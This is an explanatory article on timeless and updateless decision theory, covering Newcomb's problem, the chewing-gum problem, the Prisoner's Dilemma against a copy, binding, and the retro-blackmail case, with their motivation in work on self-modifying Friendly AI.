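# Timeless and Updateless Decision Theory as a Formal Basis for Friendly AI

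## What are decision theories, and what was a Friendly AI meant to be?

Timeless decision theory (TDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) are two accounts of how a rational agent should choose. An agent that follows either theory chooses as if it were determining the output of its own decision procedure wherever someone runs or predicts that procedure. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed TDT, and the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed UDT. Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory* dates Dai's proposal to August 2009 and Yudkowsky's paper to 2010. Both theories came from a group of people who wanted to reason formally about a Friendly AI, a hypothetical, highly capable AI that reliably acts for human benefit and continues to do so as it changes itself.

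A decision theory is a rule for working out what an agent should do, given what it believes and wants. Philosophers use such rules to say which choices are rational, and a programmer could in principle build one into a machine to choose its actions. The established theories agree about nearly every ordinary choice but disagree about a small group of unusual ones, in which some fact about the world is correlated with the agent's act but not caused by it. The case for TDT and UDT starts from these unusual choices.

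### Expected utility, and two ways to compute it

Most decision theories start from a utility function, a rule that assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. Since an act rarely guarantees one outcome, the agent multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds the results to get the act's expected utility. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) gives an example in which vanilla ice cream has utility 5, chocolate 10 and nothing 0. A 30% chance of vanilla then has an expected utility of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, and a 10% chance of chocolate has 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the agent should prefer the chance of vanilla. The agent need not be selfish, because it can assign its highest utility to other people's welfare.

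The arithmetic needs a probability for each outcome "if I do this", and that phrase has two readings.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) takes it as an ordinary conditional probability. Write a for an act, x for an outcome and u(x) for the outcome's utility. Then:

EU(a) = Σ u(x) · P(x | a)

Here P(x | a) is the probability of outcome x given the information that the agent does a, and the sum runs over all outcomes. An EDT agent picks the act that it would most prefer to learn it had done.

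Causal decision theory (CDT) changes one term:

EU(a) = Σ u(x) · P(x | do(a))

The expression do(a) comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and stands for an intervention that sets the act to a, regardless of what would normally have led to it. Someone who notices that the pavement is wet should think it more likely that it has rained, but someone who wets the pavement with a bucket of water learns nothing about the rain. To work out a probability under do(a), one draws a diagram of what causes what, cuts every arrow that leads into the act, sets the act to a and lets only its effects change. A CDT agent therefore picks the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility.

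EDT and CDT usually give the same answer. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares note that they agree whenever everything that correlates with the act does so because the act causes it. They can disagree when a correlation has some other source.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case of this kind, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in box B if it forecast one-boxing, and otherwise left the box empty. The agent's choice cannot change what is already in the box.

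Yudkowsky's 2010 paper has a predictor that has never been wrong in a thousand games. Yudkowsky and Soares use one that is right 99% of the time, which makes the sums more informative. Treat each dollar as one unit of utility. An EDT agent computes:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So an EDT agent takes one box. It would do the same with a much less accurate predictor. If the predictor's accuracy is p, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × p in expectation, and taking both is worth $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − p). One box is worth more whenever p is above 0.5005, which is only slightly better than a coin toss.

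EDT cannot compare the options if the agent is already certain that it will two-box. One-boxing then has a probability of zero, so P(x | one box) is undefined. The sums above apply to an agent that has not ruled out either choice in advance.

A CDT agent, by contrast, treats its act as an intervention. Let q be its probability that box B is full. The intervention doesn't change q, because the act has no effect on the box. Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000 × q, and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × q + $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever q is. This is an argument from dominance: if one option is better in every state the world might be in, and the agent cannot influence which state that is, the agent should take that option. Yudkowsky, who thinks the conclusion is wrong, illustrates its appeal by supposing that box B has no back, so that a friend behind it can see inside. Whether she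 sees a million dollars or nothing, the contents give her no reason to wish that the agent would leave the other thousand on the table.

The argument against two-boxing is that one-boxers nearly always leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand, as two-boxers can foresee. Causal decision theorists reply, following Allan Gibbard and William Harper in 1978, that a predictor who pays people for a foolish choice will make fools rich without making the choice wise. The two camps agree on the facts of the story but disagree about whether an agent's predictable winnings are evidence of the quality of its decision rule. Much of the later argument for TDT and UDT depends on the claim that they are.

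### The chewing-gum problem

An engineer cannot simply adopt EDT, because it does not always do better. The standard case against it is Solomon's problem, named after a version about King Solomon. Yudkowsky retells it with chewing gum, partly because earlier versions about smoking contradict what everyone knows about smoking.

Imagine a medical study which finds that 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, against 10% of people who do not. That looks like a good reason to avoid gum. Then a second study reports on a gene, CGTA, that most gum-chewers carry, and gives these death rates:

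| | Chews gum | Does not chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% die | 99% die |
| Lacks the gene | 8% die | 11% die |

Chewing gum lowers a person's risk whichever row they are in. It does so because saliva from chewing kills the bacteria responsible, as laboratory tests in the story show. Chewers die more often overall only because the gene causes both the abscesses and the taste for gum.

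Suppose that half the population carries the gene, and that 90% of chewers carry it but only 10% of non-chewers. A CDT agent that does not know its own genes keeps the probability of the gene at 50% whatever it does. Chewing gives a death rate of 0.5 × 89% + 0.5 × 8% = 48.5% and abstaining gives 55%, so the agent chews. An EDT agent treats its choice as evidence about its genes. If it chews, it has a 90% chance of carrying the gene, and its risk of death is about 81%. If it abstains, the risk is about 20%. It therefore abstains, giving up real protection to avoid bad news about a gene it already has or lacks.

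Defenders of EDT can reply with the philosopher Ellery Eells's "tickle defence". The gene works by producing a desire for gum, and an agent can notice that desire before it acts. The desire is already evidence of the gene, and chewing adds no more, so EDT recommends the gum. The defence is less convincing when the agent cannot observe its own urges, and Eells extended it to cover that case by letting the agent treat its own tentative decisions as evidence. By Eells's own account, however, the extended argument also leads an EDT agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and so to give up the million.

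Many people want to take one box and also chew the gum, but it is hard to say what rule they are following. The philosopher Brian Skyrms described a similar case in 1980, with an arterial lesion in place of the gene. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, smoking is harmless and pleasant, and the lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. They value the pleasure at $1,000 and avoiding cancer at $1,000,000. In both this case and Newcomb's problem, something the agent cannot causally affect determines whether they get the million, and the agent then decides whether to take a sure thousand. Gibbard and Harper thought the two problems had the same structure. If so, a consistent person must either take both boxes and smoke, or take one box and abstain. Nozick had already challenged one-boxers to name a difference that would justify treating the cases differently.

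Yudkowsky thinks there is one, and that people sense it intuitively. In his 2010 paper, he reports giving Newcomb's problem to four friends who had never heard of it, followed by a case about soda and ice cream built like the gum problem. Three took one box, and all three then gave the causal answer in the second case, though one had first said the opposite. He concedes that four friends are very weak evidence, but their answers show that some people naturally give this combination, which neither EDT nor CDT produces in its standard form.

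### The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

A predictor with a near-perfect record may look like a philosopher's invention. The same puzzle arises without one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players in separate rooms each choose to cooperate or defect, once, with no communication. The table gives illustrative payoffs, the first player's number first:

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
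| First cooperates | 2 / 2 | 0 / 3 |
| First defects | 3 / 0 | 1 / 1 |

The textbook advice for playing against a stranger is to defect, because defecting scores one point more whatever the stranger does. But if the second player is an exact copy of the first, with the same beliefs, wants and way of reasoning, and faces the same question, both will reach the same conclusion. They will either both cooperate and get 2 points each, or both defect and get 1 each.

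An EDT agent cooperates, because its own cooperation is conclusive evidence that the copy cooperates too. A CDT agent defects. If q is its probability that the copy cooperates, cooperating is worth 2q and defecting is worth 3q + (1 − q) = 2q + 1. Defecting is worth one point more for every q, just as taking two boxes was worth $1,000 more. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and get 1 point each, when both could have got 2 by cooperating.

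David Lewis argued in 1979 that this dilemma is a version of Newcomb's problem. With the stakes that Yudkowsky and Soares choose, a player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate, $1,000 if both defect, $1,001,000 for defecting against a cooperator and nothing for cooperating against a defector. These are exactly the four possible payouts from Newcomb's boxes, with the copy's choice replacing the prediction. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter defended cooperation in such cases in the 1980s under the name "superrationality", and Yudkowsky presents TDT as a formal version of that idea.

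Unlike a human being, a computer program could easily have an exact copy to play against, and other programs might inspect its code to work out what it will do. These puzzles therefore describe situations that an artificial agent might meet.

### Friendly AI

Yudkowsky coined the term "Friendly AI" and developed the idea during the 2000s at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit research group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). "Friendly" was a technical term meaning that the system's actions would be good for people, even after it became far more capable than they are.

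Friendly AI was a response to worries about an AI that could improve its own design. Each improvement would make the machine better at finding the next, and before long its makers might have no practical means of correcting it. Yudkowsky argued that designers should therefore build friendliness in from the start, while assuming that their first design would contain mistakes. Because the goals would be part of the code the machine could edit, they had to be good at the start and also survive every later rewrite, along with whatever else in the program made the machine act on them.

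This is why people at the institute wanted arguments as close to mathematical proof as possible. Suppose each rewrite carries an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of damaging the goals. After a thousand rewrites, the probability that the goals are still intact is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. After ten thousand, it is below one in twenty thousand. Testing the first version helps little, because the version that matters is a later one that nobody has seen and that may be much cleverer than its testers. A proof that each version passes the right property on to the next would cover the whole chain, if anyone could find one.

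Adam Keiper and Ari Schulman, editors of the journal *The New Atlantis*, argued that guaranteeing friendly behaviour would always be impossible, because better software and faster computers do not resolve hard ethical questions. Their objection is mostly about which values to put into the utility function. The institute also regarded that problem as unsolved, and treated it separately from the question of how a machine should choose once it has a utility function.

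Decision theory was relevant to the second question because proving anything about what a machine will do requires an exact statement of how it decides. The available formulas were those of EDT and CDT, and Yudkowsky thought each gave a wrong answer in one of the problems above. A more important defect for this purpose was that a machine that ran CDT and could rewrite itself would sometimes choose to replace it.

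## Why would a self-modifying AI need a new decision theory?

A CDT agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem has a reason to change its own code beforehand. Suppose a predictor that is right 99% of the time will examine the agent on Wednesday, fill the boxes that evening and offer them on Friday. On Monday the agent can still affect what the predictor will find. It can expect $990,000 if it turns itself into a one-boxer and $11,000 if it doesn't, so CDT recommends the rewrite. If it still runs CDT on Friday, it will take both boxes, because it can no longer influence their contents.

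Yudkowsky's 2010 paper calls an agent dynamically consistent if the choice it now wants to make later is the one it will want to make when the time comes. The CDT agent is not, because on Monday it wants to take one box on Friday, but on Friday it wants to take two. The paper calls an agent reflectively consistent if it would not want to replace its own decision procedure when it has the chance. The CDT agent fails this test too, since on Monday it would rather run something other than CDT.

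People also make plans that they later want to break, but usually for a different reason. Ulysses told his crew to tie him to the mast because he expected the Sirens' song to change what he wanted. The CDT agent values money equally on both days and learns nothing surprising in between. It changes its mind only because the prediction has now been made.

An agent could precommit, as Ulysses did, but Yudkowsky (2009), in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, calls this a burdensome retreat to second best. The agent must find a way to bind itself in time and accept whatever sacrifice that requires, whereas an agent with a better decision procedure would just take one box on Friday.

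### The argument and its premises

The case for a new decision theory goes like this:

1. An AI that can rewrite its own code can choose which decision procedure it will run from then on.
2. A CDT agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem will choose to replace CDT.
3. CDT therefore does not endorse its own continued use.
4. So if designers prove something about an AI on the assumption that it runs CDT, their proof may not apply to the AI's successors.

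This was a serious matter for people who hoped to prove that each version of an AI would pass its friendliness on to the next. A short biography on the website Edge, *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky*, describes the foundation he sought as a "reflective decision theory" for agents that keep stable preferences while rewriting their source code.

The argument assumes that the machine can choose its decision procedure, which is true by stipulation. But the machine also needs a way to compare the candidates, and Yudkowsky admitted in 2010 that no general formal framework for comparing decision algorithms existed. The comparison is easy in Newcomb's problem, where all that matters about an algorithm is how many boxes it takes. In general, the value of running an algorithm depends on every problem it will meet, how other agents react to it and what it will later turn itself into. Claims about what a CDT agent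 would become therefore rested on particular cases. Abram Demski, who worked on these questions at MIRI, later offered the beginnings of a framework in *Understanding Trust*, which represents an agent as a map from observations to actions and marks some of the actions as self-modifying. Demski describes the results as preliminary sketches.

The claim that a CDT agent would rewrite itself also depends on timing. Burgess (2004), in *The Newcomb Problem*, divides the problem into two stages, before and after the predictor gathers information for its forecast. In the first stage an agent should commit itself to one-boxing, since it can still influence whether the million goes into the box. In the second stage the rational option is to take both boxes. Burgess compares this with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire will pay you a million dollars if at midnight you intend to drink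 an unpleasant but harmless toxin the next afternoon. You get the money before you would have to drink, so you have a reason to form the intention but no reason to carry it out. Burgess thus accepts that an agent should commit to one-boxing in the first stage and that taking both boxes is rational in the second, a combination Yudkowsky regards as inconsistent.

Not every CDT agent will rewrite itself, either. In the example above, the rewrite is worth $979,000 to an agent that is certain to face Newcomb's problem. If the agent puts the chance at one in a million, the rewrite is worth about 98 cents, and a small risk of introducing a bug would be enough to deter it. The premise is most likely to hold for an AI that can edit itself with little effort or risk and expects other agents to predict it often.

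An agent that uses causal decision theory (CDT) replaces it because the replacement scores better by the agent's existing utility function, so this kind of rewrite gives it no reason to change its goals. However, its designers can no longer infer its successors' decisions directly from its present code. They could instead try to work out in advance what CDT would turn itself into and prove things about that. Researchers at MIRI later worked this out in outline, but the replacement had a serious weakness of its own.

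### Which problems count against a decision theory?

It is easy to invent a problem in which a given decision procedure does badly. In Yudkowsky's example, the Alphabetical Box, the prize goes only to agents whose algorithm chooses between options by alphabetical order. An agent that picks the same option by weighing the consequences gets nothing. Almost any agent that expected this test, including one that runs TDT, would want to adopt the alphabetical algorithm.

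If this counted as a failure of reflective consistency, no procedure could pass, since someone can always build a box that rewards a different one. The criterion therefore has to be limited to some class of problems. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky limits it to fair problems, where the payoff depends on an agent's algorithm only through the type of decision it produces. The Alphabetical Box is unfair by this standard, but Newcomb's problem is fair because its predictor rewards everyone who takes one box, whether they chose it by calculation or superstition.

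Gibbard and Harper reply that the predictor is merely rewarding irrationality, which in effect claims that the two cases are not so different. A causal decision theorist can agree that anyone who takes one box can get the million, but still object that the predictor pays according to a forecast made before the choice. On Friday the agent cannot affect that forecast any more than it can affect which algorithm it started with.

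The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) that Yudkowsky and Soares count one-boxing as rational because they judge a pattern of behaviour by how well it serves the agent. In a later post, Schwarz agrees that anyone who can commit to one-boxing before the prediction should do so, and adds that this would turn their future self into an automaton that is sure to take one box. If so, the rewrite on Monday is a sensible act by a causal decision theorist, and nothing follows from it about what a free agent should choose on Friday.

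This is a good defence of CDT as an account of rational choice, but it doesn't help an AI's designers much. They need to know which decision theory the AI will use after it modifies itself, and it will no longer be using CDT.

The restriction to fair problems mattered for TDT as well. In the comments under Yudkowsky's 2009 post, Wei Dai described a game run by Omega, a nearly infallible predictor. Omega has built two AIs that run TDT and cannot modify themselves. A contestant submits a third AI, and Omega shows its code to the other two. Omega then picks two of the three to play a Prisoner's Dilemma, without telling them whom they face. Each gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets nothing.

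Suppose the contestant submits an AI that runs CDT. Each of Omega's AIs has an even chance of facing the other TDT program, which will make the same choice it does, or the CDT program, which will defect. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5, and defecting has an expected payoff of 1, so Omega's AIs cooperate. The CDT program defects against them and gets 6. If the contestant submits a TDT program instead, everyone cooperates and it gets 5. So even a contestant who follows TDT should submit CDT, and Dai argued that if the contestant had to play in person, it should rewrite itself to run CDT.

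Yudkowsky replied that the game lies outside the class of problems for which he had claimed reflective consistency. Omega's AIs react to how a player's decision depends on theirs, not directly to the decision itself, so two algorithms face different payoffs. The reply is fair, but AIs that can read one another's code might well respond to how the others reason, and the claim for TDT does not cover those encounters. Yudkowsky called the dilemma interesting and listed the underlying question, which of two such agents in effect decides first, as an open problem.

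### Is the ability to bind oneself enough?

If a CDT agent can see that CDT will serve it badly, perhaps designers could give the AI good goals and a passable decision theory, and let it repair the decision theory itself. Philosophers had already discussed much the same idea as "binding", which means irrevocably committing oneself to a future course of action. Rewriting its own code would be a very thorough way for an AI to do this.

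Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, defend CDT along these lines. In their main example, Satan's Apple, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, speeding up so that he finishes in a finite time. She may keep any finite number of pieces, but if she takes infinitely many, God will expel her from the Garden of Eden. If Eve is sure that taking one piece will not influence her later choices, she does better to take it, whatever she does about the others. The same is true of every piece, so she takes them all and is expelled.

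Eve could avoid this by binding herself at the start to take a million pieces and then stop. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that binding can be indispensable even for a perfectly rational person whose values never change. But they hold that Eve is still rational if she cannot bind herself, and that she is unlucky to be in a situation where lacking this ability harms her.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects this defence. If Eve could bind herself, she would be in a different situation, with more options. That she would be all right there doesn't excuse a rule that leads her to disaster in her actual situation. The excuse might work if every rule led to the same disaster, but some do not. Meacham describes one of these, cohesive decision theory, which recommends whatever the agent would have bound itself to do, judged by its initial beliefs. The theory is a close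 relative of UDT and doesn't require the agent to have willpower or to have made an earlier promise.

Meacham was building on older work. Edward McClennen had argued for "resolute choice", in which an agent settles on a plan and keeps to it, even when recalculating partway through would favour abandoning it. David Gauthier had argued that people should assess whole courses of action rather than each act separately. Meacham points out that under such theories, Eve may not take all the pieces if she has previously planned to stop. Brian Skyrms had observed in 1982 that choosing a decision rule is itself a decision problem, and called a rule "self-recommending" when it selects itself. This idea is almost the same as Yudkowsky's reflective consistency.

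In his version of the test, Meacham considers only agents who expect to update their beliefs properly, keep the same utilities and follow the rule being tested. An agent that expects to forget something or acquire new desires, or that doubts it will follow the rule, may reasonably want its later self to follow a different one. Even with these cases excluded, neither CDT nor EDT always recommends itself. Satan's Apple is the counterexample for CDT, since Eve would rather follow a rule that made her stop.

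EDT also fails, as in a betting case that Meacham takes from Arntzenius. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether the bet will win. If an EDT agent hears that it will win, it bets on the Red Sox, because winning $2 is better than winning $1. If it hears that it will lose, it also bets on the Red Sox, because losing $1 is better than losing $2. It therefore bets on the Red Sox every time and can expect to lose $7 over the ten games. A CDT agent ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees and can expect to gain $7. Before hearing any predictions, the EDT agent would choose to bind itself to betting on the Yankees.

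Binding solves the EDT agent's problem in the baseball case and Eve's problem in the Garden, but it doesn't solve every problem for CDT. Meacham imagines a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor makes the forecast before the agent is born. Nothing the agent does can affect that forecast, so a CDT agent has no reason to bind itself to one-boxing. It takes both boxes and gets a thousand dollars. An AI would be in the same position if someone predicted its behaviour from code written before it first ran.

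### What CDT would turn itself into

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, take up the objection that an AI could repair itself, and use the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy to show where the repair stops. The payoffs are the same as before, and events happen in this order:

- At time 1, a CDT agent has a chance to rewrite itself.
- At time 2, someone copies it.
- At time 3, each of the two resulting agents has a chance to rewrite itself.
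- At time 4, they play the Prisoner's Dilemma once.

At time 1 only one program exists, so whatever the agent does to it will causally affect both players. If the agent rewrites itself to cooperate with its copy, both will cooperate and it will get 2. If it leaves itself alone, both will defect and it will get 1, so CDT recommends the rewrite.

If the agent misses this chance, it could still make the same change at time 3, but by then the copy is a separate machine. CDT treats the copy's choice as fixed, so staying a defector is worth one point more than becoming a cooperator, just as in the original dilemma. Both agents refuse the rewrite and get 1 point each. But they are identical and face the same choice, so if one had accepted the rewrite, the other would have too.

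The agent's utility function and the formula it uses are the same at both times, but what it counts as open to its influence has changed. Soares and Fallenstein use the term "optimization target" for an agent's preferences together with its way of working out what would happen if it acted differently. A CDT agent's optimization target drifts because at every moment more of the world falls outside its causal reach, and the agent begins to treat that part as fixed.

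At time 1 the agent can foresee the drift and will want to prevent it. According to Soares and Fallenstein, under CDT it should therefore adopt a procedure that always chooses the best act given the causal picture at time 1. People in the field call this replacement "son of CDT". It cooperates with copies made after time 1, and it takes one box if the predictor examines it after time 1. If the copying or the prediction came earlier, it behaves as CDT would. Yudkowsky had reached a similar conclusion in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, where he called CDT's replacement a "crippled and inelegant form of TDT".

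One might accept a machine that did badly only in situations that began before it was switched on. Few such situations could exist unless someone deliberately created them.

### Blackmail with the original code

Soares and Fallenstein begin their argument with a simple case, counterfactual blackmail, in which a wealthy AI trades on the stock market. A researcher who is known to be honest and very good at predicting AI systems obtains the AI's source code. The researcher has also written a virus that would crash the market and cost both of them at least $150 million. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day, and the AI can stop it only by paying the researcher $100 million within that time. Because the researcher would share the losses, they will release the virus only if they are quite sure that the AI will pay.

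Once the virus is out, a CDT agent compares a loss of $100 million with a loss of at least $150 million, and pays. The researcher can foresee this from the agent's code and so releases the virus. If the agent would refuse to pay, the researcher would foresee that and not release the virus, so the agent would lose nothing.

An AI can deal with this case by modifying itself early enough. If a CDT agent knows that the researcher is about to steal its code, it will rewrite itself to refuse such demands, and would even pay for the chance to do so. The researcher then sees from the stolen code that the agent will refuse, and gives up the plan.

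Retro blackmail removes this escape by giving the researcher the AI's original code. The damage and the demand are the same as before. The AI understands the situation and can rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. The researcher knows this and uses the original code to predict whether the AI will rewrite itself.

Call the change that would make the AI refuse to pay "the patch". The researcher has to work out whether an agent with the original code would install it, which in effect means running a model of the AI. The possible results for the AI, in millions of dollars, are:

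| | Model installs the patch | Model declines the patch |
|---|---|---|
| AI installs the patch | 0 | −150 |
| AI declines the patch | 0 | −100 |

If the model installs the patch, the researcher expects a refusal and does not release the virus, so the real AI loses nothing whether or not it installs the patch itself. If the model declines the patch, the researcher expects payment and releases the virus. The real AI then loses $150 million if it has installed the patch and $100 million if it has not.

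The model is based on the AI's original code, which nothing the AI does now can causally affect. A CDT agent therefore treats the column as fixed. In both columns, declining the patch is at least as good as installing it, and in the second it saves $50 million, so the agent declines. The same reasoning leads the model to decline, and the researcher collects $100 million. If the AI is certain that the model will decline, it would even pay up to $49 million to stop someone from installing the patch for it.

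An earlier rewrite does not help. Even if the agent considers the patch on the day it first runs, before any researcher has seen its code, the original code already exists. Reasoning by CDT, the agent concludes that its choice has no effect on what a future blackmailer would find in that code. Son of CDT treats the past the same way, so it pays too. Soares and Fallenstein therefore conclude that self-modifying systems that approximate CDT would not settle on a satisfactory procedure by themselves.

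It is less clear how much this should worry a designer. The blackmailer must have the AI's original code, be able to predict the AI from it and be willing to risk a large loss. An AI that kept its origins secret, or had no rivals able to predict it, might never meet such a blackmailer. But the prediction need not be perfect. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that an AI's own programmers might be able to predict whether it will cooperate with them 90% of the time. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent who matches the agent's choice that often, the expected value of cooperating is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the expected value of defecting is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. Cooperating is better whenever the opponent matches the agent more than 75% of the time.

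The argument against leaving the repair to the AI also has a gap, because it applies only to an agent that judges every proposed change by its existing decision theory. Yudkowsky and Dai rejected CDT after thinking about examples and deciding that it gave the wrong answers, not by calculating the causal benefits of rejecting it. An AI capable of this kind of philosophy might notice the flaw in its decision theory and fix it. Its designers would then have to trust its philosophical judgement, and nobody had described good philosophical judgement exactly enough to support a proof.

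In the table, an agent with the original code can only end up in two of the four cells. Either it and the model both install the patch and it loses nothing, or they both decline and it loses $100 million. A CDT agent declines because it also gives weight to the two cells where their choices differ. Choosing a whole policy in advance, as UDT does, is enough to defeat ordinary blackmail, but Soares and Fallenstein point out that CDT with only this change would still pay in the retro case. To install the patch, the agent has to treat the model's choice and its own as a single output of the algorithm they share.

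## How does timeless decision theory arrive at a choice?

An agent that follows timeless decision theory (TDT) represents its decision with an extension of the causal graphs that causal decision theorists use. In this graph, the agent's choice and any accurate prediction of that choice both depend on the output of the agent's decision procedure. The agent works out what would follow from each possible output and selects the one with the best results.

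### Causal graphs

A causal graph has a node for each uncertain fact and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. In Yudkowsky's example, the season affects whether it rains and whether a sprinkler is on, both of these affect whether the pavement is wet, and wetness affects whether it is slippery. Each node depends only on its direct causes and on some chance factors of its own. The probability of any full combination is therefore a product of five terms:

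P(season) · P(rain | season) · P(sprinkler | season) · P(wet | rain, sprinkler) · P(slippery | wet)

Wetting the pavement with a bucket of water, as in the earlier example, is an intervention on the "wet" node. It sets that node to "wet" and removes the fourth term from the product, leaving the other terms unchanged.

The method assumes that the chance factors behind different nodes are independent, so the graph must contain a cause for every correlation. Suppose you roll a die and send the result to two friends, who each add a die roll of their own. Their totals are correlated because both include your number. But anyone who already knows your number learns nothing more about one total from hearing the other.

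### Two calculators

*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* describes two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to compute 123 × 456. Suppose you have inspected every transistor in both but have not done the multiplication yourself. If you learn that the calculator on Mars shows 56,088, you will conclude that the one on Venus does too. But under the rules of an ordinary causal graph, you should learn nothing about one display from the other, because you already knew all the physical causes of both.

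Treating the two displays as independent can lead you to make a bad bet. Suppose a reliable friend tells you that the product is either 56,088 or 56,808, and you think each is equally likely. An ordinary graph then gives a 50% chance that the displays differ. If you believed that, you would pay up to $50 for a ticket that pays $100 if they differ, even though it is worthless as long as both machines work.

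Yudkowsky's solution is to add a node for the unknown result of 123 × 456, with an arrow to each display. He argues that a person can assign probabilities to the product even though it is a fixed number, because probabilities measure a person's ignorance, and anyone forced to bet on the product needs some degree of belief about it. He includes the node because the graph makes bad predictions without it, not because he thinks an abstract number physically moves the circuits.

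Yudkowsky distinguishes an algorithm, which is a template such as "multiply by X", from a computation, which has all its inputs filled in and so gives the same output wherever it runs. A timeless decision diagram has a node for the computation that produces the agent's decision.

### The formula

The 2009 formula tells the agent to choose the action A that maximises this sum:

Σ Utility(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe)

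Its parts work as follows:

- Utility(O) and the sum over possible outcomes O work as they do in the formulas for EDT and CDT.
- "This computation" is the one that is evaluating the formula. The formula refers to itself, using a technique from mathematical logic that goes back to Kurt Gödel.
- The symbol □→ means "if this were so, that would follow". The agent sets the node for its computation to A, as one would set the pavement to "wet", and follows the arrows forward to O.
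- "Rest of universe" stands for the other facts the agent takes as given. These include the starting state of its own computation, so the agent has already allowed for whatever made it the kind of agent it is.

CDT uses almost the same sum but sets the node for the agent's physical act. A TDT agent evaluates the formula by assuming each possible output in turn, so it does not need to know its choice beforehand. Running itself to find out what it will do would lead to a regress.

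### Newcomb's problem and the chewing gum

In Yudkowsky's version of Newcomb's problem, the agent is a computer program called Andy. The predictor copies Andy after he arrives at 7 a.m., runs the copy through the whole experiment, and puts the million in box B only if the copy takes one box. Andy chooses at 8 a.m. In the diagram, the node for Andy's computation has arrows to Andy's choice and to the copy's choice, which determines what is in box B.

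If Andy follows CDT, he changes the node for his act at 8 a.m. and leaves the copy's choice alone, so taking both boxes looks better. If he follows TDT, he changes the node for the computation. Setting it to "one box" makes the copy take one box too, which fills box B and gives Andy $1,000,000. Setting it to "both boxes" gives him $1,000, so he takes one box. If the predictor is right only 99% of the time, the expected payoffs are $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, the same as for an EDT agent.

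The predictor can take a short cut to Andy's answer, without running a full copy of him, by ignoring details that don't affect it, such as the colour of the walls. Gauss similarly found the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one at a time. If the short cut provably gives the same answer, Yudkowsky lets it share Andy's node. If it is only reliable, he draws an arrow from Andy's computation to the prediction and attaches a probability, though he considers his reasoning here somewhat ad hoc.

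In the chewing-gum version of Solomon's problem, a TDT agent again changes the node for its own computation. This node has an arrow to chewing but none to the gene, so the probability of the gene stays the same whatever the agent decides. Since gum reduces the risk with or without the gene, the agent chews. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, states that under TDT's successor, functional decision theory (FDT), an agent will choose as a CDT agent would whenever only its own act depends on its decision procedure.

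Yudkowsky also asks why chewing would be correlated with the gene. If everyone were a causal decision theorist and had read the research, everyone would chew, and chewing would not be evidence about anyone's genes. He therefore supposes that people without the gene follow a simple form of EDT and avoid gum, while the gene makes its carriers run a different computation and chew. A carrier who imagines this computation outputting "avoid gum" must imagine all the other carriers avoiding gum too. Avoiding gum would then no longer be a sign of good genes, and more carriers would die.

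### An opponent who copies you 80% of the time

Exact copies are an extreme case. Suppose the agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as before, against an imperfect copy that makes the same choice 80% of the time. The diagram has an arrow from the agent's computation to the opponent's choice, with a probability of 0.8 attached. The expected payoffs are:

- Cooperate: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6
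- Defect: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

The TDT agent cooperates, because 80% is above the 75% break-even point for these payoffs.

That threshold depends on what the opponent does when it is not an exact copy. Suppose it is an exact copy 80% of the time and otherwise a program that always defects. Cooperating is still worth 1.6, but defecting is now worth only 1. With this kind of opponent, cooperating is better if the opponent is an exact copy more than half the time.

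The reason the two players match also matters. Suppose they make the same choice 80% of the time only because the organiser paired them by a gene linked to cooperation. The opponent's choice then does not depend on the agent's computation, just as the gene for throat abscesses does not, so a TDT agent defects. An EDT agent that cannot detect the gene's influence on itself would still cooperate. TDT therefore needs more information than EDT, because one cannot tell which diagram is right from how often two players have agreed.

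### Four arguments for changing the computation

Yudkowsky gives four arguments for imagining alternatives in this way. One is that a TDT agent can test its predictions by trying the other option. Suppose a CDT agent knows that box B was full in 63 of the last 100 games. If it ignores what it knows about its own choice, it will expect a 63% chance of getting $1,001,000 by taking both boxes, and will bet $100 at good odds that box B is full. When it takes both boxes, it finds box B empty. A TDT agent expects $1,000,000 from taking only box B and $1,000 from taking both, and would get the expected amount whichever it tried.

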